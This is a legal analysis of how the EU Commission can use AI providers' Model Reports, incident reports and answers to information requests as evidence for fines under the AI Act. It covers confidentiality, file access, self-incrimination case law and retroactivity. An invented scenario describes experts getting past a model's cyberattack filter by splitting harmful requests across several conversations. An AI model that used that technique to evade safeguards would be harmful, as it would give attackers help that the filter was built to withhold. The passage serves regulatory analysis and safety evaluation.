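Suppose a signatory with a worldwide turnover of EUR 10 billion launches a model on 1 March 2027. The model is good enough at hacking that the company's Framework requires a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks. The company sends its Model Report the same day and writes that the filter stopped 98 of 100 harmful requests. It adds that it has not tested the filter against attackers who split one request across several conversations. It rates the remaining risk as "moderate" and therefore acceptable.

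The AI Office asks the company about the gap during a technical compliance dialogue and finds the answer vague. On 12 April, the Commission sends a request under Article 91 for the Model Report, the test records and the documents behind the launch decision. The company answers truthfully on 3 May. The documents include a note in which a safety engineer estimated that the missing test would take three weeks, and a manager replied that the launch date could not move.

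In June, experts evaluate the model for the Commission and get past the filter with split requests in 60 of 100 attempts. On 2 August, the company adds a system that monitors accounts across conversations, and only 5 of 100 attempts succeed when the test is repeated. The company also updates its Model Report, because the experts' finding has undermined the report's original justification. The changelog records the date of the repair, so the company has documented that the problem lasted five months.

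The Commission opens proceedings in September and sends its preliminary findings on Monday, 4 October. Under the Procedural Regulation, the time to reply starts on the next working day. If the Commission grants only the minimum time, the company has until the end of 25 October to reply.

#### The possible charges

| Charge | Main evidence | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to mitigate a systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | The admission in the report and the 60 successful attacks | Attackers gained too little help for the risk to be systemic at EU level |
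| Inadequate adversarial testing, Article 55(1)(a) | The admission and the engineer's note | The company did test the model, and the filter is a separate piece of software |
| Misleading information, Article 101(1)(b) | None | The company disclosed the gap in March and answered the request truthfully |
| Refusal of access or of requested measures, Article 101(1)(c) and (d) | None | The company cooperated |

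The first charge is the strongest, and it depends at least as much on the evaluation as on the report. If the experts had got past the filter in only 2 of 100 attempts, the Commission would have proved that the company did not test a filter that worked. It might still bring the second charge, but it would have trouble proving the first, that the company left the risk unmitigated. The second charge also raises a new legal question, because Article 55(1)(a) refers to adversarial testing "of the model" and the company skipped a test of a filter. The Commission would reply that the Code requires safeguards to be robust against deliberate attack, and that nobody can know whether they are without attacking them.

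The company would struggle to deny negligence, because it knew that the test was missing and how long it would take, and launched anyway. The Commission might also allege intent, but the note proves only that the company decided to skip the test, and the manager may have sincerely believed that the filter would work. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission would have little reason to try to prove intent.

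#### The amount

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's EUR 10 billion turnover, or EUR 300 million. Article 101 refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year", which in competition cases means the year before the decision. If the courts read Article 101 the same way and turnover grows to EUR 12 billion while the case is pending, the maximum rises to EUR 360 million.

The Commission must weigh the factors listed in Article 101 when it sets a fine below the ceiling. The law gives no formula for doing so, but the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In this case, the ease of the attacks and the manager's note would raise the amount, while the absence of any known victim, the repair after five months and the company's record under the Code would lower it.

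If the Commission started at EUR 90 million, or 0.9% of turnover, and reduced this by a third because the company disclosed the gap and otherwise followed the Code, the fine would be EUR 60 million. These figures are guesses, and an official could defend much lower or higher ones.

The fine would be higher if the company had claimed in its answer of 3 May that it tested split requests "without significant findings", although its own records showed no such test. The third charge would then apply even on the narrow reading of Article 101(1)(b), because the false statement would answer a formal request. The Commission would refuse the reduction and add EUR 50 million for the false answer, for a total of EUR 140 million. The Act doesn't settle whether two infringements share one ceiling or have one each, but that wouldn't affect a fine of this size.

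The company might have avoided a fine by offering the monitoring system as a binding commitment in June, before the Commission decided to open proceedings. The Commission would have had to weigh a quick repair against the value of setting a first precedent. Alternatively, the company could have delayed its launch by three weeks. A company of this size turns over about EUR 580 million in that time, but only a small part of it would have come from the new model.

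## Do confidentiality rules stop the AI Office using a report against its author?

The AI Act's confidentiality rules limit who else may see a company's report, but the Commission can still quote the report in a case against that company. Similarly, a tax office may not show a taxpayer's return to the neighbours, but it can rely on the return to penalise the taxpayer. To keep its report out of a fining case, a company would need a rule restricting what the Commission may use the report for, and the Act has no such rule for general-purpose models. Confidentiality becomes an obstacle only when the Commission wants to use one company's report against another.

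### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, so as to protect five interests that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page lists:

- intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, particularly inspections, investigations and audits
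- public and national security
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings
- classified information

Only the first mainly protects the company. The second and fourth protect enforcement, so a company that used Article 78 to block a fining case would be undermining one of the article's own purposes. The preamble doesn't help the company either, since the aim of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

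Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the information, including trade secrets, that the Commission obtains from model providers under Articles 53 and 55. Article 53(7) covers the technical documentation, and Article 55(3) covers serious incident reports. Article 55(3) less clearly covers Model Reports, because only the Code requires them, but Article 78 protects them anyway because it applies directly to everything the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks. Neither Article 53(7) nor Article 55(3) limits what the Commission itself may do with the information.

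Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113(b), so it also covers what signatories sent in the first year. The 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

Article 78(2) comes closest to restricting how the AI Office uses information. It requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it "for the purpose for which it was obtained". A company could argue that the AI Office obtained its incident report to contain a danger, and had to delete the report when the danger passed. This argument would probably fail, because the Office also collects reports to supervise compliance, and the Commission has five years to impose a fine. It would be much stronger after that period. Article 78(2) also limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary", but signatories send their Frameworks and Model Reports without a request.

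The confidentiality rules don't fully keep reports from outsiders either. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it, and Article 78 doesn't prevent authorities from issuing warnings. Journalists and competitors can ask for a report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The Commission can deny the request in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. An American developer may worry more about such disclosures than about an EU fine, particularly if it faces lawsuits at home.

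### The missing use restriction

Articles 88 to 94, which set out the Commission's powers over model providers, do not restrict how the Commission uses information, and neither does Article 101 on fines. The Procedural Regulation restricts only how people who read the Commission's file may use the information in it. Other EU laws do restrict the authority's own use of information, and so do the AI Act's new rules on AI systems, the products built on models.

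| Provision | Information it covers | What the authority may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 (competition law) | What the Commission collects with its investigative powers | The purpose for which it acquired the information, with exceptions for cooperation with national authorities and courts |
| Article 36 of the Digital Markets Act (rules for the largest online platforms) | What the Commission collects under that Act | Applying that Act and, for some information, merger control or data protection law |
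| Article 75a(8) of the AI Act, added in 2026 | What the AI Office collects with its powers over AI systems | "Only for the purpose of this Regulation" |
| AI Act rules on general-purpose models | None | No restriction |

The EU's amending regulation added Article 75a(8) in July 2026 but no equivalent for models. The legislators may not have thought about models, since most of the amendments concern systems. A court would still need a strong reason to read that restriction into the rules on models.

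#### Would such a clause help?

Even if one of these clauses applied to Model Reports, it would not prevent a fine for the infringement under investigation. The clause in the Digital Markets Act and Article 75a(8) both allow the authority to enforce a law, including through fines, using information that was collected under that law. Article 28 is narrower because it refers to the purpose for which the Commission acquired the information. But if the Commission requests test records to find out whether a model complies with Article 55, a fine for that model's breach of Article 55 falls within this purpose.

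A clause like Article 28 would matter if the Commission found something it wasn't looking for. Suppose it requests records about a model's defences against hackers, and the file includes an email showing that the company ignored its own copyright policy. The clause would stop the Commission from simply using the email as evidence in a copyright case. But the Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux* (1989) that the Commission may open a new inquiry to check information it found by chance in an earlier one. It could then request the email again for the new purpose. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court held that national authorities could not use companies' submissions to the Commission as evidence, but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about them when deciding whether to investigate.

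These cases also give companies their best argument for an unwritten restriction. In *Dow Benelux*, the Court relied partly on the rights of the defence, which apply under the AI Act too. A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, so a company could argue that the Commission may not use the answer as evidence for an unrelated purpose. This argument is harder to make about a Model Report, which answers no request. The Spanish case offers some support, because the Court also protected notifications that companies had filed on their own initiative to have their agreements cleared. But even if the argument succeeded completely, the Commission could still use a Model Report to show that the company breached Article 55 with the same model.

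EU competition law once had a rule that protected companies from fines for what they reported. From 1962 to 2004, under Regulation 17, the Commission could not fine a company for carrying out an agreement after the company had reported it, as long as the company stayed within what it had described. The protection ended when the Commission made its decision or, after a preliminary examination, warned the company that the agreement appeared unlawful. The AI Act has no comparable rule. Such a rule might protect a company that launched a model with a weakness it had disclosed, until the AI Office objected.

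### Who can read the Commission's file?

A company knows what its own report says, so the rules on access to the file mainly concern other evidence: test results from the Commission's experts, complaints and other companies' documents. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, a company can see the file only after it receives the preliminary findings.

After that, it can ask for access, which normally has two levels. The company receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. It must also name in advance a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who can read all accessible documents in full but may not pass the contents on to their client. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it,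 the Commission must be told.

This arrangement protects secrets but makes the company's defence somewhat harder. Suppose the Commission's experts compare the company's filter with a competitor's. The engineer who built the company's filter may be best able to find a mistake in the comparison, but will see only a redacted version. The outside advisers have one week to request a non-confidential version of a document the company hasn't received, or access for additional advisers. The Commission may grant either request only in exceptional cases, if the defence cannot do without it.

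In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold documents from the outside advisers or redact them, if the likely harm to whoever submitted a document outweighs its importance for the defence. It may also provide redacted documents instead of the full file to avoid disproportionate delay or paperwork.

#### "Information necessary to prove an infringement"

Article 8(5) denies access to the internal documents, correspondence and confidential information of the Commission and other public bodies, except for what the Commission needs to prove an infringement. Article 27(2) of Regulation 1/2003 contains the same exception.

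The exception lifts only the limits in its own paragraph, and an implementing regulation can't override Article 78 of the Act. The Commission doesn't need the exception to use a company's own report, because showing the company what it wrote reveals no secret. It would need the exception to disclose and rely on something the company had no right to see, such as a confidential memo in which the scientific panel explains how users got past a filter.

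#### Claiming business secrets

Under Article 9, the Commission may ask whoever supplied a document to mark the business secrets, justify each confidentiality claim and provide a redacted version. If they don't, it may treat the whole document as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the supplier has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure by a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

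A company may also have to mark the business secrets in a decision that fines it. This matters if the Commission publishes the decision, which the Act requires for AI systems (Article 75d) but not for models. An admission that the company skipped a test would be embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't be a business secret. Details of how to defeat the filter would be much more likely to qualify for redaction.

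### Do signatories consent by reporting voluntarily?

Under Article 9(2) of the Procedural Regulation, anyone who has "voluntarily supplied" documents is taken to agree that the Commission may let others read them under Article 8. This could worry signatories, but it does not expand the Commission's own right to use the documents.

This provision probably doesn't cover most reports under the Code anyway. It applies to documents that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened pursuant to Article 5(1)", and a company normally sends its Model Report at launch, long before any proceedings. Recital 4 of the Regulation also refers to people who "submit or have submitted" documents "in the course of proceedings". The word "obtained" suggests that the relevant purpose is the one the Commission had when the report arrived, though the Commission could argue that a report serves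 the proceedings once officials add it to the file.

A signatory gains little from winning this argument. Article 9(1), which bars the disclosure of business secrets, uses the same phrase about opened proceedings, so an earlier report would fall outside that protection too and depend on Article 78 instead. Article 8(3), by contrast, gives outside advisers access to "all documents" on the file, whenever the Commission received them, so they can normally read the report whether or not its author agreed.

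It is also unclear which documents a company supplies voluntarily. Serious incident reports are mandatory under Article 55, so they aren't voluntary. Model Reports probably are, because the Code imposes no legal obligations. Answers to requests are harder to classify. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests in August 2026 "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, and Article 75a(3) calls any answer a "voluntary reply". Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so an answer given under that threat is hardly voluntary, even if the letter is titled a simple request. The difference between voluntary and compelled answers matters more for the protection against self-incrimination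 than it does here.

### One signatory's report in another company's case

Suppose the Commission accuses company A of negligence because it never tested its filter against attackers who split a request across several conversations. Two competitors, B and C, described this test in their Model Reports. Those reports would help show what a careful developer does.

The Commission already has both reports because B and C signed the Code. Without the reports, it might struggle to get the information. Article 91 lets it request what it needs to assess the compliance of the provider it is asking, but B's compliance isn't in question, so it could only ask B to help voluntarily. Signing the Code can therefore give the Commission evidence against a company's competitors as well as against the company itself.

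Here, confidentiality does restrict the Commission. Article 78 protects B's trade secrets from A, and B can ask for redactions. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), a competition case, the Court held that a company must have the chance to go to court before the Commission discloses the company's business secrets. B could rely on the same principle. A's outside advisers might still read B's full account of its safeguards. They may use it only for that case or related proceedings under the Act, but CCIA Europe was concerned about this kind of exposure when it asked for access to be limited to those who need to know.

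The Commission can't avoid the conflict by relying on B's report while keeping it entirely secret. In *AEG* (1983), the Court disregarded documents that the Commission had used against a company without disclosing them. The Commission would have to show A enough of B's report for A to answer it, or prove the point another way. For example, it could cite the summaries that signatories publish or ask an independent expert what developers normally test.

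### From the model to the product

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office's exclusive powers over products cover AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and certain regulated products.

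A Model Report can probably support a case about such a product. The Commission supervises both the model and the product, and nothing in the Act requires it to keep information about them separate. Article 75a(8) covers only information collected under Article 75a, so it doesn't apply to a report sent under the Code. Even if it did, it would allow this use. The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" an infringement to open an investigation into a product, and a Model Report could provide them.

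The ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It also applies to a system not intended for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. If a company wrote in its Model Report that testers got past its image filter in 30 of 100 attempts, and then launched an app on the model with no further protection, the report would be strong evidence that the company could foresee the result. If the app had a second filter, the AI Office would have to test the app itself, because the report describes only the model.

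The maximum fine would also be higher. Article 75c allows penalties in line with Article 99(3), which caps fines for banned practices at 7% of worldwide turnover or EUR 35 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum would be EUR 1.4 billion, compared with EUR 600 million in a case about the model. The company could argue for the lower 3% ceiling, because Article 75c(4) also applies it to infringements of "any applicable provision". For now, cases about products will mostly concern banned practices and transparency, since the main rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

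#### Evidence from a product inspection

The Commission may also be able to use information from a product case in a model case, which could be even more useful to it. When the AI Office investigates a product, it can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but it has no such inspection powers over a company as a model provider. If inspectors looking into a chatbot find an email about a skipped safety test on the model, Article 75a(8) allows the Commission to use the email "for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the duties of model providers.

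The company would object that the AI Office must state the subject and purpose of an inspection, and that *Dow Benelux* bars the use of evidence unrelated to them. Its case would be even stronger if the Office had used the chatbot as a pretext. Under Recital 33 of the amending regulation, the Office may not use a more general power to evade the limits on its specific powers over systems, and a court might apply the same principle here. If the discovery was genuine, the Office could request the email again under Article 91.

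#### Other laws and other authorities

The limit on sharing information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act looks firmer. Under Recital 32, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission should therefore not use xAI's Model Report on Grok in a case about the platform X unless the company agrees. But a recital isn't binding, and Article 75a(8) supports this one only for information that the AI Office collected under Article 75a.

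The Commission published draft procedural rules for product cases on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the rules cover time limits, business secrets and access to the file, and again reserve full access for outside advisers. They are unlikely to ban the reuse of Model Reports, because Articles 75c and 75d authorise the Commission to regulate only file access, disclosure and limitation periods.

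The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supported the safeguards for file access but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information. A signatory could be such a third party if its Model Report appeared in a case about a competitor's product.

The AI Office may also have to give parts of a Model Report to national authorities, which supervise most high-risk products that other companies build on a developer's model. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that can't complete its investigation of a product because it lacks information about the model may ask the Office for help, and the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the product complies. Article 78 requires the authority to keep the information confidential, but doesn't stop it from using the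 information against the company that built the product.

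## Can a company object that it is being made to incriminate itself?

A company can object, but the objection covers very little. EU competition law, the likely model, lets a company refuse a question if answering would mean admitting an infringement. The company must still state facts and hand over existing documents, even if they prove the case against it. Signatories mostly give the AI Office facts and documents, and no law compels them to send the most revealing parts. No court has yet ruled on self-incrimination under the AI Act, so a company would have to argue from competition cases.

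Neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation mentions self-incrimination. Regulation 17, the 1962 competition regulation, didn't mention it either. A report prepared for the European Parliament had proposed a right against forced self-incrimination, but the Council left it out. The EU courts later derived a limited form of this right from the rights of the defence, a general principle that binds the Commission even where a regulation doesn't mention it. They would probably do the same under the AI Act.

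### The rule for companies

The rule comes from *Orkem* (1989), in which a company refused to give the Commission information during an investigation of the thermoplastics industry. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not compel answers that might involve admitting an infringement, because proving the infringement is the Commission's job. According to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court objected to a request for details of "every step or concerted measure" to support price initiatives because it saw the request as an attempt to make Orkem admit to price-fixing.

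On the same day, the Court of Justice (1989) decided Solvay's parallel case on the same grounds. It added that the Commission may ask for more information even when it already has proof of an infringement, for example to establish how long the infringement lasted. A model provider therefore can't refuse a request merely because its Model Report has already given the AI Office enough evidence for a case.

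A company can be required to answer one part of a question but not another. In the Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Commission suspected a steel tube producer of attending cartel meetings. It asked for the dates and places, the names of those who attended, their travel documents, and any invitations and minutes. For any meeting where the company could find no documents, the Commission asked it to describe the purpose and the decisions taken. The judges annulled this last part of the question and upheld the rest. They also annulled a separate question about how some older agreements related to the cartel's decisions, because the company would have had to give its own assessment of decisions that the Commission considered possibly illegal.

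The same court later extended the protection to documents, including the working papers and handwritten notes of a graphite electrode cartel. The Court of Justice reversed this in *Commission of the European Communities v SGL Carbon AG* (2006). A company can't withhold a document on the grounds that it is incriminating, although it can argue later that the document means something else. A company therefore has less protection for a confession already in its files than for one the Commission asks it to write.

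Qualcomm, accused of selling chipsets below cost, objected that the Commission was making it produce documents that did not yet exist. The Court of Justice rejected this objection in *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021). The Commission may require a company to compile facts in a new document, as long as this doesn't force the company to admit an infringement. If the company and the Commission disagree about whether an answer would be an admission, the EU courts decide.

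#### Why individuals have more protection

Five days after *Qualcomm*, the Court of Justice gave individuals a much fuller right to silence in *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021). Italy's financial regulator had fined a man EUR 300,000 for insider trading offences and another EUR 50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he postponed a hearing several times and then declined to answer questions. The Court held that individuals who face punitive sanctions must still attend the hearing, but may withhold even plain facts that could help establish their liability.

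The Court gave little explanation for treating companies differently. It noted that companies are already protected against forced admissions, and that the competition cases concern penalties on companies and so can't determine what individuals may refuse to answer. The Court of First Instance had given a more practical reason in 2001, which was that an absolute right to silence would unjustifiably hinder the Commission in enforcing the competition rules. The right to silence is also meant to stop authorities from coercing an accused person, a concern that applies more to an individual than to a company with a legal department.

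An AI company could ask the Court to reconsider the rule for companies. Under *DB*, whether a sanction is criminal depends on its legal classification, the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover is severe. But the Court knew how large competition fines are when it left the company rule in place. The fuller right would matter more to an engineer whom officials question during a product inspection, though only if the engineer personally risked a punitive sanction.

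### Reports that only the Code requires

The *Orkem* rule protects a company only against compulsion. The Act doesn't require Frameworks or Model Reports, and the Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the Code. A signatory that writes "we launched before we had finished the required tests" has come close to admitting an infringement, but the Commission didn't force it to write that.

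Companies might reply that signing wasn't really voluntary, since the Commission warned those who refused to expect more requests for information. That warning does put pressure on companies, but probably not the kind that infringes the right to silence. In *DB*, the Court of Justice said the right is infringed when a suspect has to testify "under threat of sanctions", and closer supervision isn't a sanction. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission can't fine it for that.

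A better version of the argument starts from Article 55(2) of the Act, which requires non-signatories to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company therefore has to account for its safety work whether or not it signs the Code, and could arguably be fined for refusing. On this view, the Act compels the company to provide the information, and the Code only offers a convenient way to do so.

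Even then, the company would have to show that the Act forced it to admit wrongdoing, whereas a duty to demonstrate compliance requires it to show that it followed the law. Qualcomm made a similar complaint, that the Commission was asking it to prove its innocence. The General Court found that the Commission had only asked for internal documents to support Qualcomm's own claim that it had followed the case law and the Commission's guidance when it set prices. The Court of Justice left that finding in place. A provider that claims its safeguards are adequate can likewise expect to be asked for internal documents that support the claim.

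Calling the reports voluntary could help signatories argue for lower fines. SGL Carbon had answered the Commission's questions about the purpose and results of its meetings, and these answers made up about a fifth of the information requested. The Court of Justice reduced the fine by 4% for this, on top of the 30% the Commission had already granted, because the Commission could not have compelled those answers, even though it had formally requested them. A signatory could argue by analogy that the parts of its Model Report that go beyond its legal duties deserve a reduction too. The analogy is imperfect because SGL Carbon relied on a published leniency policy, and the AI Act has none.

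#### "We judged the risk acceptable"

Suppose the AI Office uses a formal request to compel a company to explain why it judged a model's risks acceptable. The company would be claiming that it complied, but its explanation could also help to prove negligence.

The *Orkem* rule probably doesn't cover a company's record that it accepted a risk. The rule protects answers that amount to admitting an infringement, but the Commission may demand facts that help to prove one, such as the fact that the company assessed a risk in March and accepted it. The Commission decides whether accepting the risk was right, and a company doesn't admit that it was wrong by recording that it once thought it was right. In any case, the Model Report already exists by the time the Office asks for it, and under *SGL Carbon* a company must hand over existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement.

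Companies would be more reluctant to hand over the annual Framework assessment, in which a signatory has to list its own lapses. Samwald and colleagues also require it to include a plan to fix any lapse that could recur. But it too is an existing document, which the company wrote because it had chosen to sign the Code, so the AI Office can demand it under Article 91.

### Incident reports

Serious incident reports involve compulsion, because Article 55(1)(c) requires them from every provider of a systemic-risk model and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to report.

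It is less clear whether the *Orkem* rule applies to a standing duty of this kind. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the Court of First Instance applied the protection from the first stage of an investigation, but a company usually has to report an incident before any investigation begins. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law the EU courts take into account, considered a comparable duty in *O'Halloran and Francis* (2007). It allowed the United Kingdom to penalise car owners for refusing to say who was driving when a speed camera photographed their car. It reasoned that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept the responsibilities that come with them. A court could easily apply this reasoning to a company that chooses to sell a model with systemic risk.

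If the *Orkem* rule does apply, it would protect little of an incident report, which mostly states facts such as when the incident began, whom it harmed, which model was involved and what the company did next.

#### Root cause analysis

The root cause analysis is the most difficult part, because it combines facts with judgement. Compare three sentences that a company might write after criminals used its model to attack a hospital:

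- "The filter did not block these 14 prompts."
- "The filter failed because we had not trained it on prompts of this type."
- "The filter failed because we did not take adequate measures against a risk we knew about."

The first sentence states a fact. In the third, the company admits infringing Article 55(1)(b) in almost the words of a Commission decision, and under the *Orkem* rule the Commission could not compel that admission. The second falls between the two because it contains an assessment, and in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* the judges annulled a question partly because answering it required one. But there the company had to assess decisions that might have been illegal. Failing to train a filter on one type of prompt isn't illegal in itself, and an incident can happen even if a company's safeguards were adequate. The second sentence is therefore probably not an admission, and a company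 would have to include it if the cause counts as "relevant information" under the Act.

Companies can partly protect themselves by reporting what happened and why in technical terms, and leaving words such as "inadequate" and "negligent" to the Commission. A company that objects to the root cause analysis could also argue that only the Code explicitly calls for it. But this would weaken its claim that it was compelled, because a company that supplies the analysis only because of the Code does so voluntarily.

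Two parts of the safety chapter's recital on incident reporting make the objection even harder to make. The first is the principle that a report isn't an admission, from which the Commission might argue that a duty to file one doesn't compel an admission. The second is Samwald and colleagues' explanation that companies must track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. A signatory that does this will have logs and internal notes on most of what led to the incident, which it has to produce. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the protected question about the purpose of meetings arose only where no documents could be found.

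Legislators can deal with this conflict directly. The GDPR requires companies to report certain personal data breaches, but under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, authorities may use such a report in fining proceedings against the company that made it only if that company consents. The AI Act has no similar provision.

### Answers to a request for information

The third class of information comes closest to the situation in *Orkem*, because the Commission asks and the company must answer. Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, though it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. If it doesn't answer, the Commission can require the information by binding decision and impose daily penalties. Qualcomm received a simple request in January 2017 and did not reply. Two months later the Commission sent it a binding decision and threatened a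 penalty of EUR 580,000 for each day of delay.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, the provider "shall supply the information requested", so it must comply with the first letter it receives. Otherwise the letter resembles a simple request, because it has to warn only of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and doesn't have to mention any right to go to court.

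Before replying to a letter headed "Simple request for information", like the AI Office's first requests, a company should check whether it has to answer. If answering is voluntary, the company can decline without risking a fine, but the *Orkem* rule does not cover anything it sends.

The table applies the competition cases to some invented questions about a filter that failed.

| Question or demand | Must the company comply? | Closest case |
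|---|---|---|
| When did you finish testing the filter? | Yes, this is a fact | *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* |
| Send us the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. | Yes, however damaging they are | *SGL Carbon* |
| Compile a table of every known bypass, by month. | Yes, even though the table doesn't exist yet | *Qualcomm* |
| Which internal documents support your claim that the risk was acceptable? | Yes, the claim is the company's own | *Qualcomm* |
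| What did you hope to achieve by launching without the test? | Arguably not, if the answer would reveal an intentional infringement | *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* |
| Why did you fail to mitigate the risk adequately? | No, any direct answer accepts the infringement | *Orkem* |

The question about the company's aims is the most debatable. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke*, the Commission accepted that it may not ask companies about the intention or purpose of their practices, because the answer might force them to admit an infringement. The purpose of a cartel meeting can be almost the whole infringement, whereas a company usually launches a model for the lawful purpose of selling it. But Article 101 requires intent or negligence, so asking what the company meant to do, or knew it was failing to do, could come close to asking for an admission. The AI Office can avoid the dispute by asking for the internal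 emails instead.

Communications with lawyers are the main exception to the duty to hand over documents. The AI Act doesn't mention legal professional privilege, but the Court of Justice recognised it as a general principle in *AM & S* (1982), another competition case. It protects correspondence with an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the EU, if the correspondence concerns the client's rights of defence. It doesn't cover in-house lawyers, and the Court kept that exclusion in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd and Akcros Chemicals Ltd v European Commission*, as Kokott (2010) had advised. A candid memo about a launch from an American developer's general counsel would therefore have no protection under this rule, and neither would one from an outside firm whose lawyers may practise only in the United States. A company also can't make a Model Report privileged by having a lawyer draft it, because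 the report is written for the AI Office.

### How to raise the objection

The simplest way to object is to answer the lawful questions and openly refuse the rest. Mannesmannröhren-Werke did this in October 1997. The Commission insisted on answers and adopted a decision in May 1998, which the company got partially annulled in February 2001. Under the AI Act, a company that refuses to answer a question risks a fine if the courts later decide that the question was lawful.

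Giving an evasive answer is worse for a company than refusing to answer. SGL Carbon didn't have to say which competitors it had warned about the Commission's investigation, but it chose to answer and left one out. The Court of Justice held that the incomplete and misleading answer showed no spirit of cooperation, and denied the company any reduction in its fine for it. A provider that gave such an answer to a request under Article 91 could also face a separate fine for supplying misleading information.

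A company may prefer to go to court before it answers. In the competition cases, companies challenged binding decisions, but Article 91 provides only for requests. The EU courts generally review acts with binding legal effects and not intermediate steps, so the Commission could argue that the company must wait until it is fined. The company would reply that the request already obliges it to hand over information, since it can be fined for refusing. The company's argument seems better, because otherwise it could get a ruling only by risking a fine or by giving the answer it believes it may withhold.

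A company that goes to court must still answer unless a judge suspends the duty. Qualcomm supplied its answers while its challenge was pending and lost the final appeal in January 2021, more than three years after it sued. A provider would at least face less daily pressure to answer, because Article 101 gives the Commission power to impose only fines, although it mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount of a penalty.

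The company's last chance to object comes when the Commission proposes a fine. The company can do so in its reply to the preliminary findings and again in court. If the judges accept the objection, they would probably disregard the forced admission and ask whether the remaining evidence is enough. In the invented case of the filter that let through split requests, that evidence would include the experts' successful attacks and the manager's note that the launch date could not move.

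## Can reports and conduct from before August 2026 support a fine?

The Commission can use a report from before August 2026 as evidence, but it probably can't fine a company for a breach that was over by then. A company that broke the Act in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 has a good defence. If a company was still breaking the Act in October 2026, a report it sent in March 2026 could help prove that.

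### Breaches that ended before 2 August 2026

Article 113 created the year in which providers had duties but faced no fines. As worded on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page, the chapter on penalties applied from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which applied only from the general starting date a year later.

The investigative powers also didn't start until 2 August 2026, although this wasn't obvious at first. In March 2025, Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) noted that the Commission had recently given 2 August 2025 as the start date for enforcement. The firm disagreed, because Article 113 sets no early date for Articles 88 to 93. The Commission now uses the later date as well.

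A company accused of a breach in the first year would rely on Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which bars punishment for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and any penalty heavier than the one that applied when the offender acted. Article 49 refers to criminal offences, but in *Dansk Rørindustri* the Court of Justice applied the principle of non-retroactivity to competition fines, which EU law doesn't classify as criminal. No fine applied in November 2025, so the company would argue that any fine for conduct that month would be heavier than Article 49 allows.

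The Commission would reply that the company already had to obey the Act. Article 101 allows a fine when the Commission finds that a provider "infringed" the Act, and sets no earliest date for the infringement. On this reading, Article 113 only determines when the Commission can start issuing fines. The fines would not surprise companies either, since Article 101 was published in July 2024. EU courts usually apply new procedural rules to earlier facts but new substantive rules only to later facts, so the Commission would describe Article 101 as a procedural power.

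The closest precedent is probably *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011). The Court let the Commission use a newer regulation to fine a steel company for a cartel that had breached a treaty that had since expired. But the old treaty had prohibited the cartel and provided for fines, so the company could foresee the consequences. In November 2025, by contrast, an AI company had a binding duty but was not yet subject to fines.

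The company's argument seems stronger for breaches that had ended by 2 August 2026, and the Commission may not intend to contest it in those cases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) announced fines from 2 August 2026 for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A company that had repaired its breach by then isn't in that group. However, the guidelines don't expressly rule out fining such a company, and no court has decided the question.

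### Breaches that continued past the date

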